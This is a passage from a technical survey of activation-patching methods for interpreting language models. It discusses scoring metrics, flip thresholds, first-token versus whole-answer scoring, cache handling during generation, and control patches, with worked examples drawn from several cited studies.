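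KL divergence can also agree closely with a very different kind of score, one based on the similarity of internal vectors. *Weight Patching* compared the two on a task about capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they gave almost identical maps of important attention heads and MLP neurons.

### A minimum probability for flips

The logit difference depends only on the two answer tokens, so it can change sign even when both are very unlikely. In the table of invented figures that introduced recovery, the patched run had logits of 13 for "Paris" and 12 for "Rome", which gave a recovery of 0.7. If "the" had a logit of 21 in that run, recovery would still be 0.7 and "Paris" would still be more likely than "Rome", but "the" would have a probability of 99.95% and the two cities would share the remaining 0.05%.

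*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compares the log-probabilities of two possible answers and calls their combined probability the "anchor mass". The anchor mass may be low because the code reads the wrong position or because the model is about to break the required answer format. The study plots the anchor mass and reports some evidence that the two answers had a reduced share of the total probability.

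In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) use prompts that contain a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight examples and a new number. They copy the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another, one layer at a time. They count a patch as a flip only if the other label becomes the more likely of the two and their combined probability is at least 0.30.

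They also pasted in a random vector of matched length. Under the rule, this flipped the answer in only about 2% of cases, while patching from a prompt with a number on the other side of 5 flipped it in nearly every case at layers 21 and 22 of Gemma-3-4B. Without a minimum probability, a vector that ruined the output could still count as a flip whenever one very unlikely label overtook the other.

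Thavarasa and Sukumar report recovery alongside the flip rate. For a single patch, the combination separates two cases in which no flip occurs:

- If recovery is too low to reach a tie, the patch may have had a partial effect.
- If recovery is high enough to reverse the logit difference, the flip must have failed the probability rule, so the patch has probably damaged the output.

Averages over many prompts can blur this distinction. Separately reporting the share of patches that fail the probability rule would help, because the flip rate counts them the same way as patches that do nothing.

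A threshold of 0.30 is also fairly permissive. If "cat" has a probability of 0.16, "dog" has 0.15 and a third word has 0.69, a switch from "dog" to "cat" counts as a flip even though the model's top prediction is the third word. The more likely label is certain to be the top token only if the two labels together have more than two thirds of the probability. A higher threshold would exclude more of the damaged outputs, but it would also exclude more patches that shift the choice between the labels while leaving some probability on other words.

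It also matters which run has to meet the minimum. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied models that name a former office-holder even though they can name the current one when the question includes a date. Their filter requires the newer name to have a probability of at least about 5% per token on the source prompt, which includes the date. This shows that the model can produce the name, but it doesn't ensure that either name is likely in the patched run. Their flip rate compares only the two names (scored over all their tokens), so adding a minimum on the patched run would be useful.

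*Beyond Patching* (2026) adds another score, the probability of one answer minus the probability of the other. When both answers are very unlikely, this difference stays close to 0 even if a patch reverses which one is more likely. A patch that raises both probabilities can also change the difference. If they go from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.6, it goes from −0.1 to −0.3, while the logit difference stays the same.

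### What two scores can settle

Computing a second score takes almost no extra compute, because the experimenter already has the logits. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports recovery for both the logit difference and the rate at which the top token changes. Using both scores shows whether a shift in the logits is large enough to change the output, but not why the logit difference moved.

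Rios-Sialer and colleagues report the log-probability of each answer separately, alongside the logit difference. The logit difference equals the log-probability of the source answer minus that of the target answer, so the two changes together account for its entire movement. In this invented example, the target run gives "Paris" a log-probability of −7 and "Rome" −3. Three patches all raise the logit difference from −4 to 0:

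| Patch | Log-probability of "Paris" | Log-probability of "Rome" | Final probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises by 3, to −4 | Falls by 1, to −4 | 1.8% |
| B | Falls by 1, to −8 | Falls by 5, to −8 | 0.03% |
| C | Rises by 5, to −2 | Rises by 1, to −2 | 13.5% |

All three patches have the same recovery. Patch A shifts probability from "Rome" to "Paris", as expected from a patch that carries information about the landmark. Patch B makes both cities less likely, especially "Rome", which suggests damage. Patch C makes both cities more likely, especially "Paris", so the site may carry information about both the landmark and the fact that a city should come next.

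The scores all come from the same logits, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it may seem. Patching a site that carries information about the country but not the city could improve every score.

When two scores disagree about the location, we can't tell from the scores alone which one is right. For head 11.10, Wang and colleagues' account of the IOI circuit supports the logit difference, but there is no such account of factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda generally advise against using probability because it can miss components that hurt the model's performance, but that doesn't show that its peak is in the wrong place.

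Having several scores also makes it easier to choose the most convincing plot after seeing the results. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing the main score before patching and reporting the others whether or not they agree with it.

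## Whether the first token stands for the whole answer

All of these scores use the model's prediction at the first answer position. When an answer has several tokens, the experimenter therefore assumes that the first one stands for the rest. The argument for this assumption has four steps:

1. By the end of the prompt, the model has settled on an answer.
2. The first token identifies that answer.
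3. Every acceptable wording of the answer begins with that token, or with one of a few that the experimenter has listed.
4. Once the first token is right, the rest of the answer follows.

If all four are true, a patch that switches the first token also switches the answer, and scoring the later tokens would only add computation. For one-token answers such as those in IOI, the last three are true by design. For longer answers, the experimenter can wrongly accept a site that determines only how the answer begins, or miss a site that determines the later tokens.

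### Other answers with the same beginning

Suppose the source prompt is "The second president of the United States was" and the target prompt is "The fourth president of the United States was". The answers, "John Adams" and "James Madison", begin with different tokens, so the pair passes the check for shared first tokens. But "John" also begins "John Tyler" and "John F. Kennedy", so a first-token score counts either as the source answer.

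The first token is a worse stand-in for the whole answer when the answer opens with "the". If the source answer is "the Netherlands" and the target answer is "Belgium", a patch that produces "the" looks like a success, even though the model might go on to write "the Kingdom of Belgium", which is still the target answer. A site that only determines whether the name takes an article would therefore pass this test. Fierro and colleagues avoid the problem by putting the article in the prompt.

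Aliases cause errors in both directions, as figures from Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, show. They asked language models 500 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions with a list of accepted aliases for each answer, and recorded both the first token and the full answer. Without any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B gave 140 correct full answers. Their counts imply the following errors for a first-token score:

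| First token that counts as correct | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Only that of the main wording | 16 | 18 |
| That of any accepted wording | 1 | 27 |

Accepting every alias almost eliminates wrongly rejected answers, but it lets in more wrong answers that begin like a right one. The model is right on 28.4% of questions when scored by the first token of the main wording and on 28.0% when scored by the full answer, but these similar overall rates hide disagreements between the two scores on 34 questions.

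A model may also write something before the answer. Ruscio and Thompson found that base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, often open with a narrating token when the prompt contains no examples. They therefore put three worked examples in every prompt. In each of the 13 models they tested, at least 94.7% of the fully correct answers then began with an accepted token. They checked this only on unpatched runs, and a patch could bring the narrating token back. A first-token score would then record a failure even if the right answer came a few words later.

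### How often the rest follows

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) directly defend scoring the first token. They trained small transformers from scratch to add four-digit numbers, with a separate token for each digit. In 5% of the training examples the sum was wrong, so the model had to memorise it. For instance, it might learn that 3012 + 2473 is 7143 instead of 5485. When given the correct first digit for these examples, the model almost always completed the right sum, even though it had never seen that sum in training.

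A thousand four-digit numbers begin with 5, so the model can't have got the other digits, 485, from the first digit alone. It must have calculated them from the numbers in the prompt. Because every digit of a memorised sum differs from the corresponding digit of the right sum, the first digit always shows which of the two the model is writing. This is a good defence of letting the first digit stand for the whole answer in a study of how models choose between memorised and calculated answers.

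When a model writes a sum one digit at a time, a first-token score can't show whether a patch changed the whole sum or only its first digit. Suppose the source prompt is 1234 + 4321, which makes 5555, and the target prompt is 3012 + 4473, which makes 7485. A patch at the equals sign might transfer only the first 5. If the model then calculates the other digits from the target prompt, it writes 5485, which is the answer to neither prompt. A first-token score would still record a complete switch to 5555.

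Du and colleagues also point to patching results in which the last position of the prompt mattered most. But they measured importance by the logit of the first answer token, which the model predicts at that position. The model predicts the second digit one position later, so other sites might matter more if that digit were scored instead. In their other task, which asks about relations between invented people, every name is a single token, so the first token is the whole answer.

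For pretrained models, the evidence is more mixed. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (not Ruscio and Thompson's paper, which has the same main title), Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) studied 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1 8B, uncertainty about the next token was highest at the start of the answer. Uncertainty at that point predicted whether the answer would be correct nearly as well as average uncertainty over the whole answer did. This fits the idea that the answer is fixed at the first token, but uncertainty would fall afterwards anyway, because the start of an answer limits how it can continue.

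They then took questions a model had answered wrongly, gave it the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. They counted only answers of at least two tokens, because otherwise the given token would be the whole answer. On three English benchmarks, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer beginnings combined.

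So the first token matters more than any other, but for at least half of the errors it isn't enough to correct the answer. Even some of the corrected answers may be guesses. A model that doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess "Paris" once it has a "P". Sok and colleagues tested for this in four models by comparing the correct first token with an incorrect one that suited the same type of answer and that the model considered about equally likely. The models continued more confidently from the correct token on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that guessing doesn't explain all of the gain.

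The first token also determines less of the answer in some languages than in others. On a multilingual benchmark, giving Gemma-3 27B the first token of the answer raised its accuracy by 20.1 percentage points in English but only 6.6 in Russian. Sok and colleagues think this is because the first token of a Russian answer is often a single letter. If so, a first-token match is weaker evidence for the whole answer in Russian, and comparing languages by first-token scores will overstate how well patches work in Russian.

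### Correct first tokens with wrong answers

Ruscio and Thompson measured the gap between the first token and the full answer more directly. They took the questions where the expected token (the first token of the answer's main wording) was not the model's top choice among tokens containing a letter or digit. They edited the final-layer vector at the last prompt position, after normalisation and just before the model converts it into logits.

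Each token in the vocabulary has a direction in this space, and its logit grows with the length of the vector along that direction. Call the vector h, the direction of the expected token u (with length 1), and the length of h along that direction π. The edit is:

new h = h + (T − π)u

T is the median value of π in the cases where the model answers correctly and begins with the expected token. The edit therefore gives the expected token as much support as it typically has when the model succeeds.

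Across eight models, the model now began with the expected token in 82.7% to 92.5% of cases, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0% of the same cases. These are the results for five of the models, next to the share of correct answers when the model chose the expected token without help (calculated from their counts):

| Model | Full answer correct when the model chose the token itself | Expected token after the edit | Full answer correct after the edit |
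|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 84.6% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81% | 82.7% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 80% | 92.5% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76% | 89.9% | 31.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 87.0% | 33.9% |

The last two columns are shares of all the edited cases, and the last one counts any alias as correct, so some of the correct answers may not begin with the expected token. Even if they all did, no more than 45% of the edited answers beginning with that token would be fully correct in any of the eight models. When the models produced the token on their own, 76% to 88% of the answers were fully correct.

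Part of the reason is probably that the two groups contain different questions. A model that produces the right first token without the edit can usually produce the whole answer, but the edit also produces that token on questions where the model may be unable to produce the rest. The edit still helps. In five Qwen3 models, 20.7% to 37.1% of full answers were correct with the edit, compared with 1.5% to 5.0% without it, when the first token had to contain a letter or digit in both cases.

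### What carries over to patching

This edit is not an activation patch, because no activation comes from a second prompt and the experimenter has to know the right token in advance. The edit also comes after the last layer, so it changes nothing that later tokens can attend to. From the second token on, the model behaves as if someone had typed the first one.

When the patch is at an earlier layer, the copied vector passes through the remaining layers, and later tokens can attend to what those layers compute from it. The patch may therefore also supply the rest of the answer, so the figures of 30.5% to 38.0% do not estimate how often a successful first-token patch produces the full answer.

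A token that reliably indicates the full answer in ordinary runs may stop doing so after an intervention. Even if the first token predicts the full answer in 90% of unpatched runs, the experimenter still has to check the patched runs.

Patching the residual stream at the last position after the last layer gives a first-token recovery of 1 by construction. But the model still generates every later token from the target prompt and the tokens already generated, so it may never complete the source answer. If the patch is slightly earlier, only a few layers remain that could carry information about the rest of the answer to later positions. A high first-token score is therefore least informative about the whole answer when the patch is in the last layers.

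A useful baseline is how often the model completes the source answer when given that answer's first token in the unpatched target run. If it does so for 35% of pairs, a patch that produces the full source answer for 36% has added almost nothing beyond the first token. A patch that produces it for 80% has probably carried more of the answer.

Ruscio and Thompson also ran true patches between two phrasings of the same question, where the model succeeded with one and failed with the other. They copied the last position's residual stream, as it entered the last quarter of the layers, from the successful run into the failing one. This produced the expected first token for 55.6% to 88.9% of the failing prompts, depending on the model. They scored these patches only on the first token, so the results don't show whether the rest of the answer followed. It may well have, because both prompts ask for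 the same fact and the successful run answered correctly.

### An outcome that comes several words later

A patch can also have a large effect that doesn't appear in the first token. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studies how models write the second line of a rhyming couplet. In one target prompt, the first line ends in "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and the source prompt replaces "fright" with "fear". In the printed example, the model opens the second line with "and hoped that" for both prompts. After a patch at the end of the first line, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

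The rhyming word, which shows the effect, comes about eight tokens after the line break on average. Both second lines in this example begin with "and", so an experimenter who scored only the first token would miss a site that changed the rhyme.

Ma and Rui instead sampled complete lines and used a pronunciation dictionary to count how many rhymed with the source prompt's word. They patched either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, one layer at a time. They used five pairs of prompts and sampled 20 lines per pair.

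In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the line break began to work, and at layer 33 it produced the source rhyme in 63% of lines. Replacing the last word's vector with zeros, or with a vector from an unrelated sentence, produced almost no source rhymes, so disruption alone doesn't explain the effect of patching the last word.

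The 63% is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs. The 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%, and the rates for single pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The count may also be slightly too low, because the dictionary doesn't contain every valid rhyme. The contrast with the other models is much clearer. When Ma and Rui patched the line break at all layers at once, Gemma-3-27B switched to the source rhyme in 67% of lines. None of the 13 other models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-70B, did so in more than 7%.

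Most of those models did switch rhymes when the patch was at the last word. Ma and Rui conclude that the models keep using that word while they write the line. If so, the vector at the line break, the last position of the prompt, does not yet determine the rhyme in these models, and the argument for first-token scoring fails at its first step for this kind of output. In Gemma-3-27B, the vector at the line break does influence how the line ends, but the first token doesn't reveal that influence.

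### Whether the patch stays in place

When an experimenter lets the model write more than one token, the code has to determine what happens to the patch after the first. Models normally store the keys and values at each position, which are the vectors that attention heads at later positions use, so that they don't have to recompute the prompt for every new token. A patch changes the stored vectors in the layers above it. The result depends on how the code handles them:

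| How the code applies the patch | What later tokens can draw on |
|---|---|
| Once, at a position in the prompt, and it keeps the stored keys and values | The first token and everything that later layers computed from the patch |
| Once, but it recomputes the unpatched prompt for the next token | Only the first token |
| At the same prompt position each time it recomputes the prompt | The same as in the first row |
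| At the newest position for every new token | A fresh copy of the source vector at each step |

If the code recomputes the prompt without the patch after the first token, a patch that carried the whole answer can look as if it carried only the beginning. Suppose the patch makes the model write "John". The model then has to continue after "John" from an unpatched prompt about the fourth president. A failure to write "Adams" would be little evidence about what the patched site carries.

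Patching the newest position at every generation step causes the opposite problem. The source vector was computed for predicting the first token, but the code inserts it again when the model should predict the second. If the patch is in a late layer, the model might write "John John John". Code that specifies the site as "the last position" can do this by accident, because the last position moves with every new token.

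None of this affects a score based only on the first token, so an experimenter can discover the problem only when extending an old experiment to longer answers. Papers that report full answers should therefore say whether the patch acts once or at every step, and whether the stored keys and values remain.

### Adding up the probability of every token

An experimenter can score the whole answer without letting the model write it. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, do this in a study of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. For an answer a with tokens a₁ to a_T, the score is the log-probability of each token given the prompt and the answer's own earlier tokens, added up:

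S(a) = log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log P(a_T | a₁, …, a_T₋₁)

The whole-answer difference is S(source answer) − S(target answer). Recovery is calculated as before, with this difference in place of the logit difference. The two differences are equal for one-token answers.

Niu and colleagues chose this score to avoid reducing a number to its first token. Their models read the height of a bar in a chart, and the second chart of a pair changes that height by one step on the axis. The answers might be 20 and 25. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, both begin with "2". In the whole-answer difference, log P("2") appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, which leaves:

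log P("5" | "2") − log P("0" | "2")

The score therefore compares the answers at the digit where they differ. Using this score, Niu and colleagues found an average recovery of 0.78 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.94 in InternVL3.5 when they patched the image region around the top of the bar. When they patched the part of the bar that was the same in both charts, the averages were 0.33 and 0.49.

The sum still covers only the two answers on the list. These invented log-probabilities for the two presidents show what can go wrong:

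| Run | "John" | "Adams" after "John" | "James" | "Madison" after "James" | First-token difference | Whole-answer difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.1 | −0.1 | −5 | −0.5 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Target | −5 | −3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −4.9 | −7.8 |
| Patched | −0.2 | −3 | −4 | −0.1 | 3.8 | 0.9 |

First-token recovery is 0.89, but whole-answer recovery is only 0.66 because the patch has not made "Adams" more likely. The whole-answer difference still favours "John Adams" over "James Madison", even though "Adams" has a probability of only about 5% after "John". If the model generated the answer itself, it would probably write "John" followed by a different surname. Reporting each token's log-probability separately would show this.

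Because the code supplies the earlier tokens of each answer, a patch can also raise the probability of a later token that the model would be unlikely to reach on its own. For example, a patch might make "Adams" very likely after "John" while leaving "John" itself unlikely. The sum over the answer's tokens would still increase. This is useful for finding sites that affect later tokens, but a higher sum doesn't mean that the patched model gives the source answer.

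Each extra token lowers the sum, so the difference tends to favour the shorter answer. Recovery is less sensitive to length because it compares the same two answers in all three runs, so a constant penalty cancels. But length can change whether the difference is positive, and so whether the patch counts as a flip.

Scoring whole answers takes moderately more compute than scoring only their first tokens. Each site needs a separate pass for each answer instead of one pass for both, and each pass is a few tokens longer. Because the answers are already known, the model can process all the tokens of an answer at once, without sampling.

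### Letting the model write the answer

A short continuation catches wordings that the experimenter didn't list. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons that support one fact in one kind of task, such as answering an open question. To test whether a set was sufficient, they replaced the subject of the prompt with placeholder letters and patched in the set's activations from the intact prompt.

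One study selected heads and neurons by the probability of the first answer token, but used looser criteria to evaluate the results. The top token counted as correct if it matched the first token of the answer, ignoring spaces and capitalization, or if one was the beginning of the other. The study also had the model generate three tokens and accepted any output that contained the answer, such as "Hmm, Paris".

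An output had to pass only one of these checks. A correct answer that begins with an unexpected token can therefore still count because of its continuation, but so can a wrong answer whose first token is right. For the two presidents, "John Tyler" would count as the source answer. To prevent this, an experimenter has to require the continuation to match. Three tokens may also be too few for a long name, in which case the model has to generate more.

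Some outputs have no fixed wording. Dumas and colleagues extended their translation experiments by patching averaged concept vectors into a prompt that asks for a definition, and the model described the concept. A definition of a cloud could begin with "A", "The" or "Visible", but so could definitions of many other things. The first token therefore doesn't show whether the model defined the right concept, and researchers have to judge the definition by its meaning.

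The judge can be a person, another language model, or a program that compares the definition with a reference text. Any judge should compare the output with both the source and target concepts, because a vague definition such as "an object that people often see" might reasonably fit either. It also helps to hide from the judge which run produced the text.

Language models used as judges can also make mistakes. Sok and colleagues used one to grade answers after supplying the first token themselves, and worried that it might favour any answer that began correctly. On a sample of answers to the multilingual questions, the judge's grades matched the researchers' checked labels 93% of the time. Most of its errors were rejections of correct answers.

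Free generation takes the most compute. For the 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B, Ma and Rui's design requires 16,000 sampled lines (80 layers, two positions, five pairs and 20 samples each). A first-token score would take 800 patched runs of one token each. An experimenter can reduce the compute by sweeping all sites with a whole-answer score, then generating full answers only at the sites that stand out and at some that don't. Choosing the sites by first-token score would miss those that affect only later tokens.

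### Lettered options

A multiple-choice question can be answered with one token. If the prompt lists "A) Paris B) Rome C) Madrid", the model only has to output "A", and the experimenter doesn't have to deal with aliases, articles or long names. But it is harder to tell what the patch has located, because the model has to retrieve the right city, find it in the list and output its letter, and a patch at any of these stages can change the answer.

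A change from "B" to "A" may therefore mean that the patch moved the letter and not the city. Giving the two prompts different orders separates these possibilities. Suppose the source prompt asks for the capital of France and the target prompt asks for the capital of Italy:

| | Source prompt | Target prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A) Paris B) Rome C) Madrid | A) Madrid B) Rome C) Paris |
| Unpatched answer | A | B |

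If the patched model answers "A", the patch has probably moved the letter or the position of the first option. If it answers "C", the patch has moved some of the content, which could be "Paris" or the question about France. If the lists had been in the same order, the answer would have been "A" in both cases.

Even a patch that moves the answer's content may not show where the model recalls the fact when the prompt has no list of options. Elhelo and colleagues compared open questions, numbered options and several other formats, and found that the sets of heads and neurons for the same fact barely overlapped between formats. On average, two formats shared about 5% of the neurons in their combined sets and 0.6% of the heads. For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, disabling the set for one format lowered performance in that format by 29% to 89%, but changed performance in the others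 by at most 8%.

The search favoured this outcome because it penalised sets of heads and neurons that also mattered for the same fact in other formats, so it could have missed those that serve every format. The experiment does show that some parts of the model matter for a fact in one format and hardly at all in another. An experimenter who uses lettered options to study factual recall should therefore patch the same sites with open questions and score the full answers before applying the result to both formats.

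## Control patches and sampling checks

A patch can completely change a model's answer without showing why it changed. Inserting a vector from outside the run disturbs the computation, and this disturbance alone may be enough to displace the original answer. Control patches test for this by changing one part of the experiment so that the proposed explanation and a rival one predict different results. The table lists six controls for an experiment that copies an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in".

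| Control patch | What it holds fixed | Expected result | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the target run's activation into itself | Everything | Exactly the unpatched output | The code alters something besides the site |
| Copy from an unrelated or shuffled source prompt | The site, the target prompt and the use of a real activation | No rise in "Paris" | Any foreign activation produces the switch |
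| Copy from another prompt with the target's answer, such as "The Trevi Fountain is in" | The right answer | "Rome" stays on top | Changing the landmark is enough to dislodge "Rome" |
| Add a random change of equal size | The site and the size of the change | No consistent move towards "Paris" | A change of that size is enough |
| Patch a layer too early to contain the information | The two prompts and the token position | No effect | The code is faulty, or the prompts already differ at that position for another reason |
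| Patch all positions at once | The two prompts and the layer | Exactly the source output, if the prompts have equal length | The code writes to the wrong place or not at all |

### Patches with an exactly known result

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied why a model often uses a word that the prompt forbids. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 28 layers, to answer questions such as "What is the capital of France?" in one word. One version of each prompt also banned the obvious answer. For 250 questions, Rana copied activations at the last position from the run without the ban into the run with it, one layer at a time.

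In the first version of the paper, the code reused a stored state that earlier patches had modified, so the result for one layer could depend on which layers had been patched before it. The corrected code starts a fresh run for every patch, and Rana checks that patching nothing reproduces the unpatched probability exactly.

Copying a run's activations back into the same run is a slightly stricter test than patching nothing. If the code reads the vector after layer 12 but writes it after layer 13, patching nothing leaves the output unchanged, while self-copying changes it. Neither test catches code that reads and writes at the same wrong position.

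Copying a prompt's activations back into the same prompt should leave the output exactly unchanged, because the code overwrites each number with the same number. Small deviations can appear if the stored activations come from a run in a different batch. Rana's main experiments used reduced-precision arithmetic, and the same prompt gave next-token probabilities that differed between batches by a median of 0.003 and by as much as 0.18. An experimenter who stores activations in one batch and patches them in another could mistake such a difference for an effect of the patch.

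Patching the residual stream at all positions also has an exact expected result when the prompts have the same number of tokens. The later layers then receive only source vectors, so the model must give the same next-token probabilities as it does on the source prompt. If it doesn't, the patch hasn't transferred the whole state.

*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) used this patch as a control in models that take recorded speech. The two recordings in a pair contain the same or nearly the same words, for example spoken once as a question and once as a statement. The score is the log-odds of "question" over "statement". Patching only the last position in Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal changed the score by +1.69 when copying from a question and by −1.80 when copying from a statement. Patching all positions at the same layer changed it by +3.19 and +1.65, so even copying from a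 statement made "question" more likely.

Peng and Nuchged take this as further evidence that the effect is specific to the last position. But if the recordings were equally long, patching all positions would give each target run the score of its source run, and the two average shifts over the same pairs would be exact opposites. Two readings of a sentence rarely last equally long, so the patch probably put many vectors in the wrong positions. If so, the control shows that a misaligned patch disrupts the model, but it provides little evidence about where the information is.

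### Sources that should not transfer the answer

To build a shuffled control, the experimenter keeps the target prompts but pairs each with a different source prompt. The Colosseum prompt might now receive an activation from "The Brandenburg Gate is in". If the original patch worked because it carried information about the Eiffel Tower, the new patch should make "Berlin" more likely without changing the probability of "Paris".

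The logit difference can hide this result because it also rises if the patch merely lowers the logit of "Rome". An experimenter should therefore report each answer's log-probability for the control too, and compare the real patch with the shuffled one instead of with 0.

Tasks with two possible answers cause another problem. If half the source prompts lead to "is" and half to "are", about half of the shuffled sources will still have the original source answer. The control will then appear to transfer the answer about half the time even if the explanation is right. Separating shuffled sources with the same answer from those with a different one solves this and adds a test. If the site carries the answer or something that determines it, a different prompt with the same source answer should work about as well as the original.

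To test whether patching itself disrupts the model, a source prompt with the same answer as the target prompt is a better control than an unrelated sentence, because its activations fit the target prompt as well as those from the Eiffel Tower prompt do. If patching from the Trevi Fountain prompt often displaces "Rome" as the answer, then a lower score for "Rome" after the Eiffel Tower patch is weak evidence that the patch transferred a city. The control can't show whether the patched site carries the city or the landmark, since transferring either would leave the answer unchanged.

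The experimenter can also keep the source and change the target to one in which the copied information shouldn't matter. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) uses this control on questions with an unstated requirement. For example, a model may recommend walking to a nearby car wash, although the car has to be there. The source prompt states the requirement. One target prompt leaves it unstated, and the control target changes the scenario so that the requirement doesn't apply.

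The score is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the tempting one. (In the control, where the requirement no longer applies, the tempting answer is the right one.) Li and colleagues set their threshold in advance. The patch had to raise the score by more than 1.0 where the requirement applied, and could change it by no more than 1.0 in the control. These are the average changes over 100 scenarios:

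| Model | Requirement applies | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +6.38 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.07 | +0.03 |

Qwen3-14B passed both tests. If the patch simply carried the answer "drive", it should also have pushed the control strongly towards "drive". The control changed only slightly, which is good evidence against that explanation. Because the researchers set the threshold in advance, they could not decide afterwards how small the change had to be.

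Still, a fall of 0.84 halves the control score, from 1.66 to 0.82, and the paper gives no confidence interval for the fall. Li and colleagues set the threshold using a typical standard deviation of 3. If the change varies that much between scenarios, a 95% interval for the average of 100 scenarios would extend about 0.6 either way, so the true change could exceed the threshold.

The paper mentions a control with shuffled sources but reports no result for it. That result would help show what the patch carried. If a source prompt about an unrelated requirement worked equally well, the site would probably carry a general signal that some requirement applies. Li and colleagues also wrote prompts with a neutral sentence in place of the stated requirement. Using these as sources would show whether an extra sentence of any kind is enough to produce the effect.

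### Random changes of equal size

A random vector contains none of the source prompt's content. When Thavarasa and Sukumar patched in random vectors of matched length, very few answers flipped.

The experimenter can match the length of the pasted vector or the length of the change it makes, and these can differ a lot. Suppose the source and target vectors both have length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. The real patch changes the target vector by

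√(10² + 10² − 2 × 10 × 10 × 0.9) = √20 ≈ 4.5

A random vector of length 10 is almost perpendicular to a target vector of the same length in a space with thousands of dimensions. Pasting it in changes the target vector by about √200, or 14.1, which is about three times the real patch's change of 4.5. It also erases everything the two prompts have in common. Adding a random vector of length 4.5 to the target vector matches the real patch more closely.

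Two changes of equal length to an activation can affect the output by different amounts. Zhang and colleagues measured this with sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Different methods of calculating the weights produce different patches from the same directions. Zhang and colleagues took one patch as the reference and rescaled the other in two ways, once to match the reference's length and once to match its KL divergence from the unpatched run, a measure of the total change in the model's output probabilities.

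They tested 304 new cases in which Llama-3.1-8B had to choose between "is" and "are":

| How they matched strength | Switches lost, out of the reference's 175 | Extra switches | Average difference in effect from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 11 | 1 | 0.181 logits |
| Equal KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 0.021 logits |

These figures show that patches of equal length can differ in their effect on the output, but they don't estimate the effect of a random patch, because Zhang and colleagues compared two meaningful ones. A random change may have little effect on the output because later layers respond weakly to most directions. When it fails to switch the answer, the experimenter can conclude that length alone doesn't explain the real patch's effect, but not that other changes with an equally strong effect on the output would fail too. A random change rescaled to the same KL divergence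 would test that, although it might have to be very large.

KL matching also has drawbacks. It uses the output of the run being tested, including the probabilities of the two answers, so it may itself create some of the agreement being measured. When Zhang and colleagues left out the two answers and matched the rest of the distribution, the average difference rose only slightly, to 0.029 logits, but two switches disappeared. On a small set of sentences that required "himself" or "herself", the patches agreed less under this version of the control than without rescaling. On 24 of those sentences, matching length at each token position gave closer agreement than matching KL divergence (0.012 against 0.047 logits).

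Sometimes no rescaling produces a match. For one group of artificially constructed patches in the same task, the search found a match in 16 of 40 cases. Across the tasks, cases that matched only after a wider search generally differed more from the reference, so leaving out the failures makes the patches look more alike than they are.

### Early layers

At the start of the network, the last positions of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the Colosseum prompt both contain only the vector for "in", so patching there can't change anything. A few layers later, the last position may still contain little or nothing about the landmark, so a large effect from patching it would suggest a bug in the code.

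Peng and Nuchged patched layer 1 as a control. For questions and statements in Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech model with 28 layers, the average shift was 0.00 at layer 1, compared with 1.15 at layer 26. They conclude that the effect isn't a generic consequence of swapping activations. This goes too far, because the last token is the same in both prompts and its two vectors are probably almost identical this early in the network, so the patch hardly disturbs the model. Testing for disturbance at layer 26 requires patching in a clearly different vector there, such as one from a shuffled source.

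Similarly, in Rana's sweep, no patch in layers 0 to 17 changed the average probability of the forbidden word by as much as 0.01. Rana points out that later layers can still read the ban from other positions. The model may therefore process the ban in early layers at the words that express it, which this experiment didn't patch.

### Why late patches at the last position almost always work

Patching the last position after the final layer produces the source prediction by construction. With a patch one layer earlier, only one layer can still bring in information from the target prompt. Recovery therefore tends to rise towards 1 near the end of the network, whatever the task.

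In Rana's successful cases, where the model obeyed the ban, restoring the vector from the run without the ban had these effects on the probability of the forbidden word:

| Layers | Average change in probability |
|---|---|
| 0–17 | Less than 0.01 in either direction |
| 18–19 | +0.01 to +0.03 |
| 20–23 | +0.01 to +0.06 |
| 24–25 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| 26 | +0.24 |
| 27 | +0.38 |

The largest effect, at layer 27, is the average probability of the word without the ban minus its average probability with the ban. Rana could have calculated it without patching anything, so it isn't evidence about that layer. The small effects at layers 24 and 25 are more informative. The model still suppressed the word after those patches, so the last two layers probably get much of the ban's effect from other positions.

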